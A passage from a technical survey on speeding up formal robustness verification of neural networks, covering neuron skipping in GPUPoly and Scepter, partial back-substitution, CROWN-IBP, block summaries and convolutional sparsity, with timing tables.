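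The claim of identical results is therefore not strictly true of the algorithm that keeps the best candidate, though the practical effect appears to be small. Müller and colleagues ran GPUPoly and the CPU version of DeepPoly on the first 500 test images for each of six fully connected and convolutional networks, and report that both verifiers produced the same number of proofs on every network.

### BoxPoly and the batch

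In their 2026 paper on Scepter, Singh and colleagues treat the skipping analysis as a separate method called BoxPoly. It keeps the interval bounds of stable neurons and refines the others by back-substitution, as g1 does above. Their correctness result is that Scepter's generated BoxPoly program returns the same bounds as a general BoxPoly program. They do not claim that BoxPoly returns the same bounds as DeepPoly.

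BoxPoly always bounds the output property in full. The sign of a hidden neuron's input is enough to settle its ReLU, but a verifier that compares scores needs the value of the output's lower bound, for example to see how far a failed proof was from succeeding.

According to Singh and colleagues, GPUPoly and auto_LiRPA both implement BoxPoly. auto_LiRPA is a library that computes CROWN-type bounds for general network architectures. The α,β-CROWN verifier gets its bounds from auto_LiRPA, so it probably also has the option to refine only unstable neurons. Neuton, the system Scepter builds on, and LUNA, a newer bound propagator, also support the method.

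Scepter refines a neuron for every input region in a batch if the neuron is unstable for at least one of them. It also refines any neuron whose interval has an infinite or invalid endpoint. Refining the same neurons for every region keeps the matrices rectangular, but the selected set grows with the batch. If 10% of neurons were unstable in each of ten regions, independently across regions, the shared set would contain about 65% of the layer. Real regions have more unstable neurons in common than that, because some neurons have values near zero for many images. GPUPoly avoids this growth because it processes one input at a time.

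The number of selected neurons varies from run to run, but Scepter's generated code requires matrices of fixed shape, so Scepter processes the selected rows in fixed-size groups. If the last group is incomplete, Scepter repeats the last row to fill the group and discards the extra results. This does not change the bounds, because the rows do not depend on each other.

Selecting which neurons to skip adds steps that are negligible only if the back-substitutions are large enough. On very small networks, these steps can take longer than the work they save. For a network with 110 neurons, Singh and colleagues measured 0.45 ms per image for GPUPoly's full DeepPoly analysis and 0.53 ms for its BoxPoly analysis. With auto_LiRPA, the times were 0.33 ms and 0.52 ms. On a CIFAR-10 network with six hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, BoxPoly cut GPUPoly's time from 9.0 to 4.9 ms but raised auto_LiRPA's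 from 15.9 to 17.2 ms.

### The effect of training

The number of unstable neurons depends strongly on the training method. PGD training uses inputs near each training image that fool the network. This makes the network harder to attack but is not meant to make it easy to verify. Certified training methods such as DiffAI compute bounds on the network's outputs during training and adjust the weights so that these bounds prove the correct label. This favours weights that keep the bounds narrow, so fewer neurons have intervals that contain zero.

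Müller and colleagues tested two versions of ResNet18, a residual network with 18 layers and 558,000 neurons. The median time was 397 seconds for the PGD-trained version at ε = 1/500 and 16.9 milliseconds for the DiffAI-trained version at ε = 8/255. The DiffAI-trained version was about 23,500 times faster even though its ε was nearly 16 times larger, and a larger ε normally widens all intervals and makes more neurons unstable.

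The two versions have the same layer sizes, so the operation count of a full analysis is the same for both. The measurements of Singh and colleagues on an Nvidia A100 GPU confirm that the whole difference comes from skipping. They used ε = 0.001 for the DiffAI version and ε = 0.00004 for the PGD version, and timed each system with and without skipping:

| System | DiffAI, all neurons | DiffAI, skipping | PGD, all neurons | PGD, skipping |
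|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUPoly | 97.2 s | 0.218 s | 99.3 s | 36.3 s |
| auto_LiRPA | 14.8 s | 0.419 s | 14.7 s | 8.9 s |
| Scepter | 8.0 s | 0.146 s | 8.4 s | 5.0 s |

Without skipping, each system takes almost the same time on the DiffAI and PGD versions. Skipping makes GPUPoly 446 times faster on the DiffAI version and 2.7 times faster on the PGD version. For auto_LiRPA, the factors are 35 and 1.7. These times are not comparable with those from 2021 because the GPU and the ε values differ.

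On the DiffAI version, skipping removes nearly all back-substitution from hidden layers. Scepter takes 79 ms for interval analysis and 86 ms for CROWN-IBP, which uses interval bounds for all hidden layers. BoxPoly takes 146 ms, less than twice as long as interval analysis. On the PGD version, interval analysis also takes about 80 ms, but BoxPoly takes 5 seconds.

Interval bounds are probably too wide to settle many neurons in the later layers of the PGD version. In Müller and colleagues' experiments, CROWN-IBP proved robustness for none of the 823 images tested on this network. GPUPoly proved it for 648 of them, but had to do most of the back-substitution.

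The DiffAI-trained ResNet18, which is faster to verify, is also much less accurate. It correctly classified 372 of the first 1,000 test images, while the PGD-trained one correctly classified 823. The time of 16.9 milliseconds is therefore GPUPoly's time on a network trained for verification, and it can't be used to estimate the time for an accurate network of the same size.

### Run times with a long tail

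The share of stable neurons also varies from image to image, so run times vary too. For normally trained and PGD-trained networks, Müller and colleagues found that GPUPoly's run times roughly follow a normal distribution, so the median is close to the mean and describes a typical image well.

For networks trained with DiffAI or CROWN-IBP, the analysis finishes very quickly on most images but takes orders of magnitude longer than the median on a few. Müller and colleagues attribute this to early termination, which succeeds for most images on these networks. When it fails, GPUPoly performs a large part of the full analysis, whose cost does not depend on the training method.

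These images don't show up in a median because it doesn't depend on how long the slower half takes. If 51% of the images finish in 17 milliseconds, the median is 17 milliseconds whether the others take 20 milliseconds or several minutes.

A few slow images can take up much of the total running time. On a DiffAI-trained ResNet34 with 968,000 neurons, Singh and colleagues measured 0.41 seconds per image for GPUPoly with skipping and 492 seconds without. At 0.41 seconds each, 999 images would take under seven minutes, while a single image on which no neuron settled early would take more than eight.

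Batching can make this worse. If a verifier selects the same neurons for every image in a batch, as Scepter does, one image with many unstable neurons causes the verifier to refine those neurons for all the other images too. Grouping images that have similar numbers of unstable neurons after the first interval pass would limit the effect.

Planning a run over a whole test set therefore requires the total or mean time. A high percentile, such as the time within which 99% of the images finish, helps in setting a time limit per image. A trial run for estimating these numbers has to be large enough to include some slow images. If one image in 200 is slow, a trial of 20 images will contain no slow ones about 90% of the time.

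## Stopping back-substitution before the input layer

Early termination doesn't help with neurons that stay unstable, and these can still take many seconds per image on PGD-trained networks. For these neurons, a verifier can use partial back-substitution, which stops at some layer before the input and inserts the concrete bounds already stored for that layer. The resulting bounds are valid but can be wider than those of full DeepPoly.

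### Why the bound is valid at every layer

After each step of a back-substitution pass for an upper bound, the verifier has a weighted sum of the neurons of some layer k, plus a constant, that is at least as large as the neuron being bounded for every input in the region. It analysed layer k earlier, so it already has an interval for each neuron in the sum. For any k, it can get a numerical upper bound by replacing each of these neurons with whichever end of its interval makes the sum larger.

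This last replacement loses precision because it treats the neurons of layer k as independent. In the two-input network, stopping the pass for g1 before the final affine step gives an upper bound of 4 instead of 3.

A ReLU step on its own never tightens a bound. Suppose an unstable ReLU output r = max(0, h), with h in [l, u], has coefficient c in an upper bound. If the verifier stops before the ReLU step, it uses r ≤ u when c is positive and r ≥ 0 when c is negative. If it takes the step, it replaces r with the upper line when c is positive, and the maximum of that line over [l, u] is also u. When c is negative, it uses the lower line λ·h, whose minimum is 0 for λ = 0 and l < 0 for λ = 1. The bound therefore stays the same or gets worse. Only affine steps can tighten it, because they add up the coefficients of different neurons, which can cancel. It therefore makes sense to limit a pass to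 an even number of steps, pairing each ReLU step with an affine step.

More steps don't always give a tighter candidate, as with the neuron t = s1 − s3 in the previous section. If the verifier keeps the best candidate, another step can't loosen a neuron's bounds as long as the stored bounds of earlier layers stay the same. But tightening one neuron's interval can switch the lower line of its ReLU from λ = 0 to λ = 1, which may loosen the bounds of a later neuron.

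In a network with branches, replacing neurons breadth-first gives better precision than replacing them depth-first, according to *ConstraintFlow* (2024), which introduces a language for specifying verifiers. This is probably because a breadth-first pass collects all the terms that lead to the same earlier neuron before it picks a line for that neuron. If one branch contributes a coefficient of +1 and the other −1, the two cancel, whereas a depth-first pass would use the upper line for one and the lower line for the other.

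### What a limit saves

With a limit of q matrix products per pass (2q steps), the pass for layer ℓ costs the number of neurons in layer ℓ times the number of weights in the q affine layers just before it. For the network with 784 inputs, six hidden layers of 500 neurons and 10 outputs, the count for one direction is:

| Products allowed per pass | Multiply-adds | Share of the full analysis |
|---|---|---|
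| 1 | 699 million | 31% |
| 2 | 1,272 million | 57% |
| 3 | 1,721 million | 77% |
| 4 | 2,044 million | 91% |
| No limit | 2,246 million | 100% |

A limit of four products per pass saves little computation on a network this shallow, but the saving grows with depth. With 34 affine layers of equal width, the full analysis needs 561 products, and a limit of two reduces this to 65.

Stopping early can also lower peak memory. If a pass starts from a layer of 4,096 neurons, its dense coefficient matrix takes 1 GiB per direction at an early layer of 65,536 neurons, but only 128 MiB if the pass stops at a layer of 8,192. Passes that start in the wide layers don't save memory this way unless they stop almost immediately.

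### How many layers are enough

The October 2026 version of the Neuton paper contains the broadest test of stopping early. Singh and colleagues defined a family of analyses, DeepPoly_p, that stop back-substitution after p layers, and varied p from 0 to the length of the network. Each variant needed a one-line change to the specification from which Neuton generates the verifier. They ran the family on 32 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which were fully connected, convolutional or residual, and had standard, PGD or DiffAI training.

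Run time rose with the back-substitution depth p. Precision, presumably the percentage of images proved robust, stopped improving at a depth that varied by network, from p = 0 to the full depth. On networks where precision levelled off early, stopping at that point cut run time by up to a factor of 139 without reducing precision.

The paper gives two answers on whether the training method predicts this depth. In the main text, which shows six networks, precision generally keeps improving with p on standard-trained networks, but on PGD-trained ones it improves at first and then levels off. The appendix, which covers all 32 networks, concludes that the training method does not predict the depth. The appendix is stronger evidence because the main text shows only two networks for each training method.

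The factor of 139 is a limited guide to the savings a user can expect, because it is the largest saving and the times come from a CPU. DeepPoly_p refines every neuron, including the stable ones that GPUPoly would skip. Networks on which p = 0 is enough probably have few unstable neurons that matter, so early termination would give much of the same saving, and the two speedups can't be multiplied together. A curve can also be flat from p = 0 because the analysis proves nothing at any depth. The larger convolutional networks ran with batches of 10 images, so if the precision figures come from one batch, losing one image in 20 could easily go unnoticed.

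*Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhong, Ta and colleagues, 2021) limited the number of back-substitution steps on eight networks and measured the width of the output intervals, averaged over images, values of ε and output neurons. Each further step narrowed the intervals by less than the one before. This is consistent with most of the gain coming from the early steps, but slightly narrower intervals can still decide a proof if the score difference is close to zero.

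Zhong and colleagues count an affine layer and a ReLU layer as separate steps, so their nine-layer networks need a limit of 18 to reproduce DeepPoly. Anyone copying a limit from one tool to another should check what each tool counts as a step. Zhong and colleagues write that the DeepPoly and GPUPoly papers had already suggested limiting the number of steps.

### Choosing a limit from sample inputs

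Since the right depth varies so much, a user has to measure it on the network in question.

1. Pick a sample of correctly classified images and fix the value of ε that the real run will use. A larger ε makes more neurons unstable, so a limit found at a small ε may be too short.
2. Run the full analysis on the sample. For each image, record the time, whether the proof succeeded, and the lower bound on the smallest score difference.
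3. Repeat with limits of 0, 2, 4, … steps and record the same quantities.
4. Take the smallest limit that proves the same images as the full analysis and gives nearly the same score differences. The differences matter because a count of proofs on a small sample is coarse.
5. Check the limit on images that played no part in choosing it. If it loses none of 100 proofs, the true loss is below about 3% with 95% confidence. With 10 proofs, the same reasoning only excludes losses above about 26%.

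If the full analysis is too slow even for a sample, the user can raise the limit until two further increases change nothing. This is weaker evidence, because precision may start to improve again at a greater depth.

A user who can't afford to lose proofs can run the analysis twice. A proof at any depth is final, so only the images that fail under the short limit need the full analysis. If the short run takes time t, the full run takes time T, and the short run proves a share a of the images, then the average time per image is

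```
t + (1 − a)·T
```

This is less than T whenever a is larger than t/T. With one product per pass in the six-layer network, t/T is about 0.31, so using both runs saves time on average if the short run proves more than about 31% of the images. If it proves 60%, the average time falls to 71% of T. The second run can also start from the concrete bounds of the first, which already settle some neurons. Images that cannot be proved at any depth always need both runs.

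### CROWN-IBP: one pass from the output

CROWN-IBP bounds all hidden layers by interval analysis and then makes a single backward pass from the output layer to the input. In the six-layer network, this takes less than 1% of the multiply-adds of the full analysis.

Back-substitution from the output still tracks relations between neurons, but it loses precision because its ReLU relaxations rest on interval bounds, which makes them looser. The first affine layer loses no precision, because interval analysis and back-substitution compute the same bounds for a layer applied directly to the inputs. CROWN-IBP and DeepPoly therefore give the same result for a network with one hidden layer.

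The difference appears in the second hidden layer. Suppose the example network has a neuron g = r1 + r2 − 1, followed by a ReLU whose output is the network's output. Interval analysis puts g in [−1, 3], and back-substitution puts it in [−1, 2]. The upper lines of the ReLU, and the bounds on the output after the pass to the input, are then:

```
CROWN-IBP:   0.75·(g + 1)   ≤   0.75·(x1 + 2)   ≤   2.25
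DeepPoly:    (2/3)·(g + 1)  ≤   (2/3)·(x1 + 2)  ≤   2
```

The true maximum is 1, and interval analysis alone gives 3. In a deep network the intervals widen at every layer, so the gap between interval bounds and DeepPoly's bounds grows. On the PGD-trained ResNet18, for example, CROWN-IBP could not prove any properties.

CROWN-IBP is most useful on networks whose training kept the intervals narrow. It is also fast enough to try first. On the largest convolutional CIFAR-10 network in the Neuton tests, which was trained with DiffAI, Neuton's CROWN-IBP took 0.57 seconds for a batch of 10 images, and its DeepPoly took 52.1 seconds. Singh and colleagues describe interval analysis and CROWN-IBP as far less precise than the other analyses on most of the 32 networks.

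### SkipPoly, ReuseCert and ZID

The Neuton paper also contains the first runs of three other analyses that shorten the pass. Of these, only SkipPoly keeps DeepPoly's precision.

SkipPoly stores the linear bounds of each ReLU output in terms of the layer before the preceding affine layer, so each replacement goes back two layers instead of one. This loses no precision in exact arithmetic because the bounds of an affine neuron are equalities, and the verifier gets the same result whether it inserts them before or after selecting the linear bounds of the ReLU. Singh and colleagues found that SkipPoly was as precise as DeepPoly on all 32 networks.

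SkipPoly was at least as fast as DeepPoly on only 16 of them, probably in part because a merged dense layer needs two full matrix products where DeepPoly needs one. With batches of 10, SkipPoly was faster than DeepPoly on 17 of the 18 fully connected networks but on only 3 of the 14 convolutional and residual ones. Merging multiplies each row of a convolution by a different slope, so the rows no longer share their weights and Neuton can't store them as compactly.

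ReuseCert stores the expressions that back-substitution produced for earlier layers and reuses them in the passes for later layers. It was faster than DeepPoly on 24 of the 32 networks, but its mean precision was 53%, compared with 74% for DeepPoly.

ZID uses DeepZ for the first layers, interval analysis for the middle layers and back-substitution for the last layer. DeepZ represents each neuron as a weighted sum of shared noise terms between −1 and 1, so its forward pass keeps track of some relations between neurons. ZID resembles CROWN-IBP but has better bounds at the start of the network. It was faster than DeepPoly on all 32 networks and more precise than interval analysis on 22. Its mean precision was 51%, compared with 23% for interval analysis.

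The table gives Neuton's CPU times in seconds for a batch of 10 images on four of the networks.

| Network | DeepPoly | SkipPoly | ReuseCert | ZID | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 9 × 200 | 2.85 | 1.76 | 1.01 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, 7 × 1,024 | 6.57 | 5.90 | 6.40 | 1.46 | 0.54 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 34.5 | 61.5 | 6.68 | 1.05 | 0.52 |
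| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 52.1 | 92.1 | 25.2 | 1.55 | 0.57 |

ReuseCert gains little speed on the wide CIFAR-10 network but a factor of five on the large MNIST one. ZID is much faster than DeepPoly on every network in the table, so it is reasonable to try next on images where CROWN-IBP fails.

### Summaries of blocks of layers

Zhong and colleagues built BBPoly, a version of DeepPoly for CPUs that divides the network into blocks of, for example, three affine layers. When the analysis reaches the end of a block, its ordinary backward pass produces linear bounds for the block's last layer in terms of the block's start. BBPoly stores these bounds as a summary. Later passes jump over the block by substituting the summary, so the verifier can free the memory that holds the bounds of the layers inside. For residual networks, each block covers the layers that one skip connection bypasses.

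The example network shows how a jump loses precision. After two steps, the upper bound on the output y1 is g1 + 0.5·g2 + 2. A layer-by-layer pass next inserts g1 = r1 + r2 and g2 = r1 − r2, and a summary inserts the finished bounds over the inputs:

```
layer by layer:   1.5·r1 + 0.5·r2 + 2
                  ≤  x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4                         ≤  5.5

with a summary:   (x1 + 2) + 0.5·(0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1) + 2
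                  =  1.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 4.5                 ≤  6
```

In the layer-by-layer pass, the two coefficients of r2, +1 and −0.5, add up to 0.5 before the verifier selects a line. In the summary, the verifier has already used the upper line for r2 in the bound on g1 and the lower line in the bound on g2, so the two contributions can't cancel. ReuseCert loses precision in the same way.

The summaries alone cut the cost by a constant factor, so the complexity stays at O(n²N³). Adding a fixed limit on the number of steps lowers it to O(nN³). BBPoly counts a jump over a block as one step, so the same limit reaches further back than in DeepPoly. For dense layers on a GPU, the constant-factor saving would be modest, because a summary has separate upper and lower matrices and a jump over three affine layers therefore takes two full products instead of the ordinary pass's three.

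BBPoly also has a second kind of summary, which expresses the neurons at the end of each block directly in terms of the network's inputs. Back-substitution then goes back only to the end of the previous block and uses that block's summary to reach the inputs in one step. This gives a complexity of O(nN³) without limiting the number of back-substitution steps.

With blocks of three affine layers, Zhong and colleagues obtained these numbers of proofs on 100 test images, with the average time per image:

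| Network and ε | DeepPoly | Block summaries | Summaries over the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 × 200, ε = 0.005 | 92 in 3.3 s | 74 in 2.8 s | 66 in 2.6 s |
| MNIST, 9 × 200, ε = 0.01 | 67 in 3.6 s | 18 in 3.2 s | 12 in 3.1 s |
| MNIST, 6 × 500, ε = 0.02 | 89 in 8.0 s | 82 in 6.1 s | 82 in 6.0 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional, ε = 0.14 | 81 in 139 s | 77 in 78 s | 74 in 78 s |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, ε = 0.004 | 46 in 90 s | 42 in 41 s | 42 in 37 s |

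Block summaries are a reasonable trade-off on the convolutional networks, where they take about half the time and lose 4 to 7 proofs. On the nine-layer network at ε = 0.01, they save 12% of the time and lose 73% of the proofs. Increasing the block size to five affine layers on that network raised the number of images BBPoly proved from 18 to 37, in slightly less time.

Zhong and colleagues designed BBPoly for networks that DeepPoly could not finish verifying. On a DiffAI-trained ResNet18 with ε = 8/255, DeepPoly took about 41 hours for one image on their CPU. BBPoly with summaries over the input proved 29 of 46 images at an average of 984 seconds each. With block summaries and a limit of four steps, it proved the same number but took 3,212 seconds. There is no precision figure for DeepPoly on the ResNets because it proved nothing within the three-hour time limit. Peak memory for one image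 fell from 20.6 to 11.4 GB.

Later systems have weakened the case for summaries on such networks. At ε = 0.002, BBPoly was 79 times faster than DeepPoly on the one ResNet18 image that Zhong and colleagues timed with both. GPUPoly gained a larger speedup on a similar network by skipping stable neurons, with little or no loss of precision. Full DeepPoly is now also feasible on networks of this size and larger. Singh and colleagues report that Scepter completes it on VGG-16, which has 13.6 million neurons. Summaries remain an option on machines without a GPU and on accurate networks, where many neurons stay unstable.

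### Mixing forward and backward passes in transformers

Transformers process a sequence of n positions, such as the words of a sentence. Most of their layers treat each position separately, so a neuron at position 5 depends only on neurons at position 5 of the previous layer. In a self-attention layer, however, each output depends on all positions. Continuing a backward pass through an attention layer would therefore increase its coefficient matrix from n blocks to n², one for every pair of positions.

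In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) stop the backward pass at the attention layer. They use a forward pass to compute linear bounds on the attention output in terms of the input, and substitute these bounds when the backward pass reaches that layer. This reduces the cost of the backward pass by a factor of order n. The matrix of forward bounds has one column for each value in the perturbed word embeddings (the vectors that represent words), so it stays narrow if only a few words can change.

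Attention also multiplies pairs of uncertain values, which ReLU networks never do. For x in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y], Shi and colleagues enclose the product between two planes:

```
l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y   ≤   x·y   ≤   u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y
```

The lower plane is valid because (x − l_x)·(y − l_y) is never negative, and the upper plane is valid because (x − l_x)·(u_y − y) is never negative. Both planes take constant time to compute, whereas an earlier method searched for such planes by gradient descent.

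The forward part has the same weakness as a summary over the input, since the verifier selects a bound for each attention output before later terms can cancel. Shi and colleagues describe the backward process as slower but tighter, and report that the combination is comparably tight to it and much tighter than interval analysis. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still describes transformer verification as at a very early stage.

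### Random projections, for training only

To turn the final row of a pass into a number, the verifier needs the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, multiplied by ε. Computing every coefficient for this sum takes a lot of computation. In the method of *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), the exact computation means sending an identity matrix through the network, with one sample for each input value and more for each unstable neuron. The paper calls this completely infeasible for ImageNet-sized images and suggests random projections as a possible remedy.

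*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) replaces the identity matrix with a random matrix that has only r columns, with entries drawn from the standard Cauchy distribution. Multiplying a row of coefficients c1, c2, … by a column of random numbers C1, C2, … gives c1·C1 + c2·C2 + …, which also follows a Cauchy distribution. Its scale is |c1| + |c2| + …, the quantity the verifier needs. The median absolute value of such a variable equals its scale, so the median of the absolute values over the r columns estimates this quantity without computing the individual coefficients. With r = 50 and 3,072 input values, the random matrix has about 61 times fewer columns than the identity matrix. A similar estimate covers the intercepts of the unstable ReLUs, and the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of hidden neurons instead of quadratically.

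The trick relies on a relaxation in which the upper and lower lines bounding a ReLU have the same slope, as in Fast-Lin. Each layer then multiplies the coefficients by a fixed matrix, so the verifier can multiply the random matrix through the layers starting from the input. In DeepPoly the slope depends on the sign of each coefficient, so the verifier would have to compute the coefficients first.

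More importantly, the result is an estimate. It falls below the true sum about half the time, and a bound that uses too small a sum proves nothing, so a proof about a finished network still requires the exact sum. Training tolerates such errors because it uses the bound only to adjust the weights, and Wong and colleagues found that training this way did not reduce performance. Together with support for residual connections and combinations of several networks, the method reduced the provable robust error on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 from 80% to 36.4%. This error is an upper limit on the share of test images that an attacker could get misclassified.

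## Using the sparsity of convolutional and residual layers

Skipping neurons removes rows from the coefficient matrix, and stopping early shortens the pass, but each remaining row still has one entry for every neuron of the layer it refers to. In a convolutional network, most of those entries are zero because each neuron depends on only a small window of the previous layer. For two layers of 65,536 neurons with 3 × 3 filters, the dense matrix takes 16 GiB, but each row has at most 576 non-zero coefficients, less than 1% of its entries. The architecture determines which entries can be non-zero, so a verifier can store and multiply only those.

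### Dependence sets

Müller and colleagues represent the network as a graph with an edge from each neuron to every neuron that uses it directly. A fully connected neuron has incoming edges from the whole previous layer, a convolutional neuron from its window, and a ReLU output from its single input. The first dependence set D1 of a neuron x contains all neurons with an edge to x. Repeating the construction gives the later sets:

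```
D0(x)  =  { x }
Dm(x)  =  all neurons in D1(y), for every y in D(m−1)(x)
```

A neuron is defined in terms of its first dependence set, and each back-substitution step rewrites its linear bound in terms of the next set. The bound can therefore only contain neurons from the current set. A ReLU step doesn't change which positions occur in the bound, so ReLU layers are left out of the rest of the derivation, and m counts only convolutions.

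The GPUPoly paper illustrates this with three layers which have, from first to last, 6 × 6 × 2, 5 × 5 × 2 and 3 × 3 × 2 neurons (width, height, channels). The filters are 2 × 2 between the first two layers and 3 × 3 between the last two. The first dependence set of a neuron in the last layer is a block of 3 × 3 × 2 neurons, or 18 of the 50 in the middle layer. Its second dependence set is a block of 4 × 4 × 2 neurons, or 32 of the 72 in the first layer.

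A convolutional filter takes input from every channel, so dependence sets include all channels. Neurons at the same position in different channels therefore have the same dependence sets, and a verifier only has to compute the window's width and starting position.

### Width and position of the window

Suppose the current window covers W neighbouring positions along one dimension, and the next convolution to cross has filter size f and stride s, the distance between neighbouring windows. The window of the leftmost neuron starts s·(W − 1) positions before the window of the rightmost one, and the latter extends f positions from its start. Together they cover (W − 1)·s + f positions, which gives the recurrence

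```
W(0) = 1
W(m+1) = (W(m) − 1) · s + f
```

Both strides in the example are 1, so the widths are (1 − 1)·1 + 3 = 3 and (3 − 1)·1 + 2 = 4, as in the two blocks above. For a layer with C channels, each row has W(m) · W(m) · C coefficients.

The starting position follows from the accumulated stride S, the product of all strides crossed so far:

```
S(0) = 1
S(m+1) = s · S(m)
start of the window = S(m) · position of the neuron
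```

The paper's example neuron is at width 0 and height 2 of the 3 × 3 layer, counting from 0. Both accumulated strides are 1, so both windows start at width 0 and height 2. The first covers heights 2 to 4 of a layer with height 5, and the second covers heights 2 to 5 of a layer with height 6, so each ends at the last row of its layer.

The formulas assume no padding, but many networks surround a layer with a border of p zeros so that a convolution does not shrink the image. Crossing such a convolution moves the start of the window from position q to s·q − p, which can be negative. Coefficients that fall outside the layer multiply padding, which is always zero. A verifier has to clear them before the next step, because padding has no linear bounds to substitute.

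### GPUPoly's convolution step, loop by loop

GPUPoly stores the coefficient matrix as an array with one small block per row, indexed by width, height and channel within the row's window. To go from layer k to layer k − 1, it runs the following loops, where F holds the filter weights of layer k:

```
for each row i                                     parallel
  for each window position (w, h)                  serial
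    for each filter position (f, g)                serial
      a = w·s + f
      b = h·s + g
      for each channel c of layer k−1              parallel
        for each channel d of layer k              summed
          new[i][a][b][c] += old[i][w][h][d] · F[f][g][d][c]
```

The positions w, h, a and b are relative to the start of each row's window, so all rows can use the same index arithmetic even though their windows lie in different parts of the image. The loops over filter positions visit only the f × f places where the filter has weights, so the computation skips the zeros of the full weight matrix.

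For fixed w, h, f and g, the remaining loops form a dense matrix product. The left factor has one row per neuron i being bounded and one column per channel d. The right factor is a small matrix of filter weights with one row per channel d and one column per channel c. The product sums over d and can be computed in parallel over i and c. Entries for neighbouring channels c are also adjacent in memory, so the GPU can process them together.

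Müller and colleagues leave the other loops serial. Running them in parallel would need extra care, because different combinations of loop indices write to the same entry, and their contributions have to be added together. With stride 1, for example, w = 0 and f = 1 give a = 1, and so do w = 1 and f = 0. The published pseudocode sets the entry to zero inside the serial loops, which, taken literally, would erase earlier contributions. An implementation has to clear the new matrix once, before the loops start.

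With 65,536 rows, 64 channels and a 3 × 3 window, back-substituting through another 3 × 3 convolution takes 9 · 9 = 81 matrix products, each multiplying a 65,536 × 64 matrix by a 64 × 64 matrix.

### A transposed convolution for every row

Back-substitution through a convolutional layer applies a transposed convolution to each row of coefficients. An ordinary convolution computes each output as a weighted sum of a window of inputs. A transposed convolution instead multiplies each input value by the whole filter, spreads the result over a window of outputs, and adds the results where windows overlap. Each row has different coefficients and needs its own transposed convolution, so a pass that starts from 65,536 neurons is like sending 65,536 small images backwards through the layer.

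The small network in the Scepter paper by Singh and colleagues is one-dimensional, so the process is easy to follow by hand. A convolution with three weights maps inputs x0 to x6 to h0 to h4, ReLUs give r0 to r4, and a second convolution with three weights maps these to y0, y1 and y2. Suppose the first filter is (1, 3, 1), the second is (1, 2, 1), and the lower lines of the five ReLUs have slopes 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0. All weights are non-negative, so lower bounds need only these lines. The coefficients in each neuron's window are then:

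| Lower bound on | Over r | Over h | Over x |
|---|---|---|---|
| y0 | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 3, 2, 3, 1 |
| y1 | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 7, 5, 1 |
| y2 | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 5, 7, 2, 0 |

The windows in each row of the table start one position after those in the row above. For y0, the coefficient 1 of h0 becomes 1, 3, 1 over x0 to x2, and the coefficient 1 of h2 becomes 1, 3, 1 over x2 to x4. Both contribute 1 at x2, so the coefficient there is 2. The window grows from 3 to (3 − 1)·1 + 3 = 5.

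All three neurons have the same coefficients over r, because a convolution uses the same weights at every position. After the ReLU step they no longer share coefficients, because each ReLU has its own slope. To find the right slope for each coefficient, a verifier needs the neuron's position in the layer, which is the window's start plus the position within the window.

The method still works after GPUPoly removes the rows of stable neurons, because each row has its own block. The index array that records which neuron a row belongs to also gives the start of its window. If a pass starts from a fully connected layer, the dependence set is the whole previous layer and the matrix has no zeros to leave out. Fully connected layers are often small, though, and the pass can still use a convolutional layer's filter instead of its full weight matrix. If the pass starts from an output layer with ten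 scores, going back through a convolutional layer takes one transposed convolution on a batch of ten images.

### The saving for 65,536 neurons

A layer of 32 × 32 positions with 64 channels has 65,536 neurons. With 3 × 3 filters and stride 1, each convolution widens the window by 2, so the window is 2m + 1 positions wide after m convolutions, including the layer's own. The table gives the size of the coefficient matrix in single precision for one bound direction (lower or upper).

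| Convolutions crossed | Window | Coefficients per row | Matrix size | Share of dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 3 | 576 | 151 MB | 0.9% |
| 2 | 5 × 5 | 1,600 | 419 MB | 2.4% |
| 4 | 9 × 9 | 5,184 | 1.36 GB | 7.9% |
| 8 | 17 × 17 | 18,496 | 4.85 GB | 28% |
| 12 | 25 × 25 | 40,000 | 10.5 GB | 61% |
| 16 | 32 × 32 (full) | 65,536 | 17.2 GB | 100% |

At 16 convolutions the formula gives a width of 33, so the window covers the whole layer and no longer saves memory. Some coefficients are still zero, but a window size shared by all neurons can't exploit them. A neuron in a corner can reach only 17 × 17 positions, and averaged over all neurons, about 59% of the coefficients can be non-zero.

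Sparsity still reduces the arithmetic after it stops saving memory. GPUPoly's first product takes 65,536 · 576 · 576, or 21.7 billion, multiply-adds, about 13,000 times fewer than the 281 trillion of a dense product. Once the window covers the whole layer, each neuron still has only 576 incoming weights, so a step takes 2.5 trillion multiply-adds, 114 times fewer than a dense product.

Small windows also make partial back-substitution more attractive for convolutional networks. If each pass is limited to two matrix products, the window in these layers grows to at most 7 × 7 and the matrix to at most 0.82 GB.

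Real networks usually shrink the image as they get deeper, which changes where the memory goes. The ResNet18 that Müller and colleagues tested has 558,000 neurons. This matches the usual design for 32 × 32 images, which has five convolutional layers of 32 × 32 × 64 followed by four layers each of the other three sizes in the table below. The first layer of each smaller size has stride 2. For the last layer of each size, the largest matrix in its pass would be:

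| Layer being bounded | Rows | Largest window | With windows | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 × 64 | 65,536 | 9 × 9 | 1.4 GB | 17.2 GB |
| 16 × 16 × 128 | 32,768 | 23 × 23 | 4.4 GB | 8.6 GB |
| 8 × 8 × 256 | 16,384 | 32 × 32 | 4.3 GB | 4.3 GB |
| 4 × 4 × 512 | 8,192 | 32 × 32 | 2.1 GB | 2.1 GB |

The second row shows the effect of the stride. The window is 7 wide in the first 16 × 16 layer. That layer's stride-2 convolution widens it to (7 − 1)·2 + 3 = 15, and four more convolutions widen it to 23.

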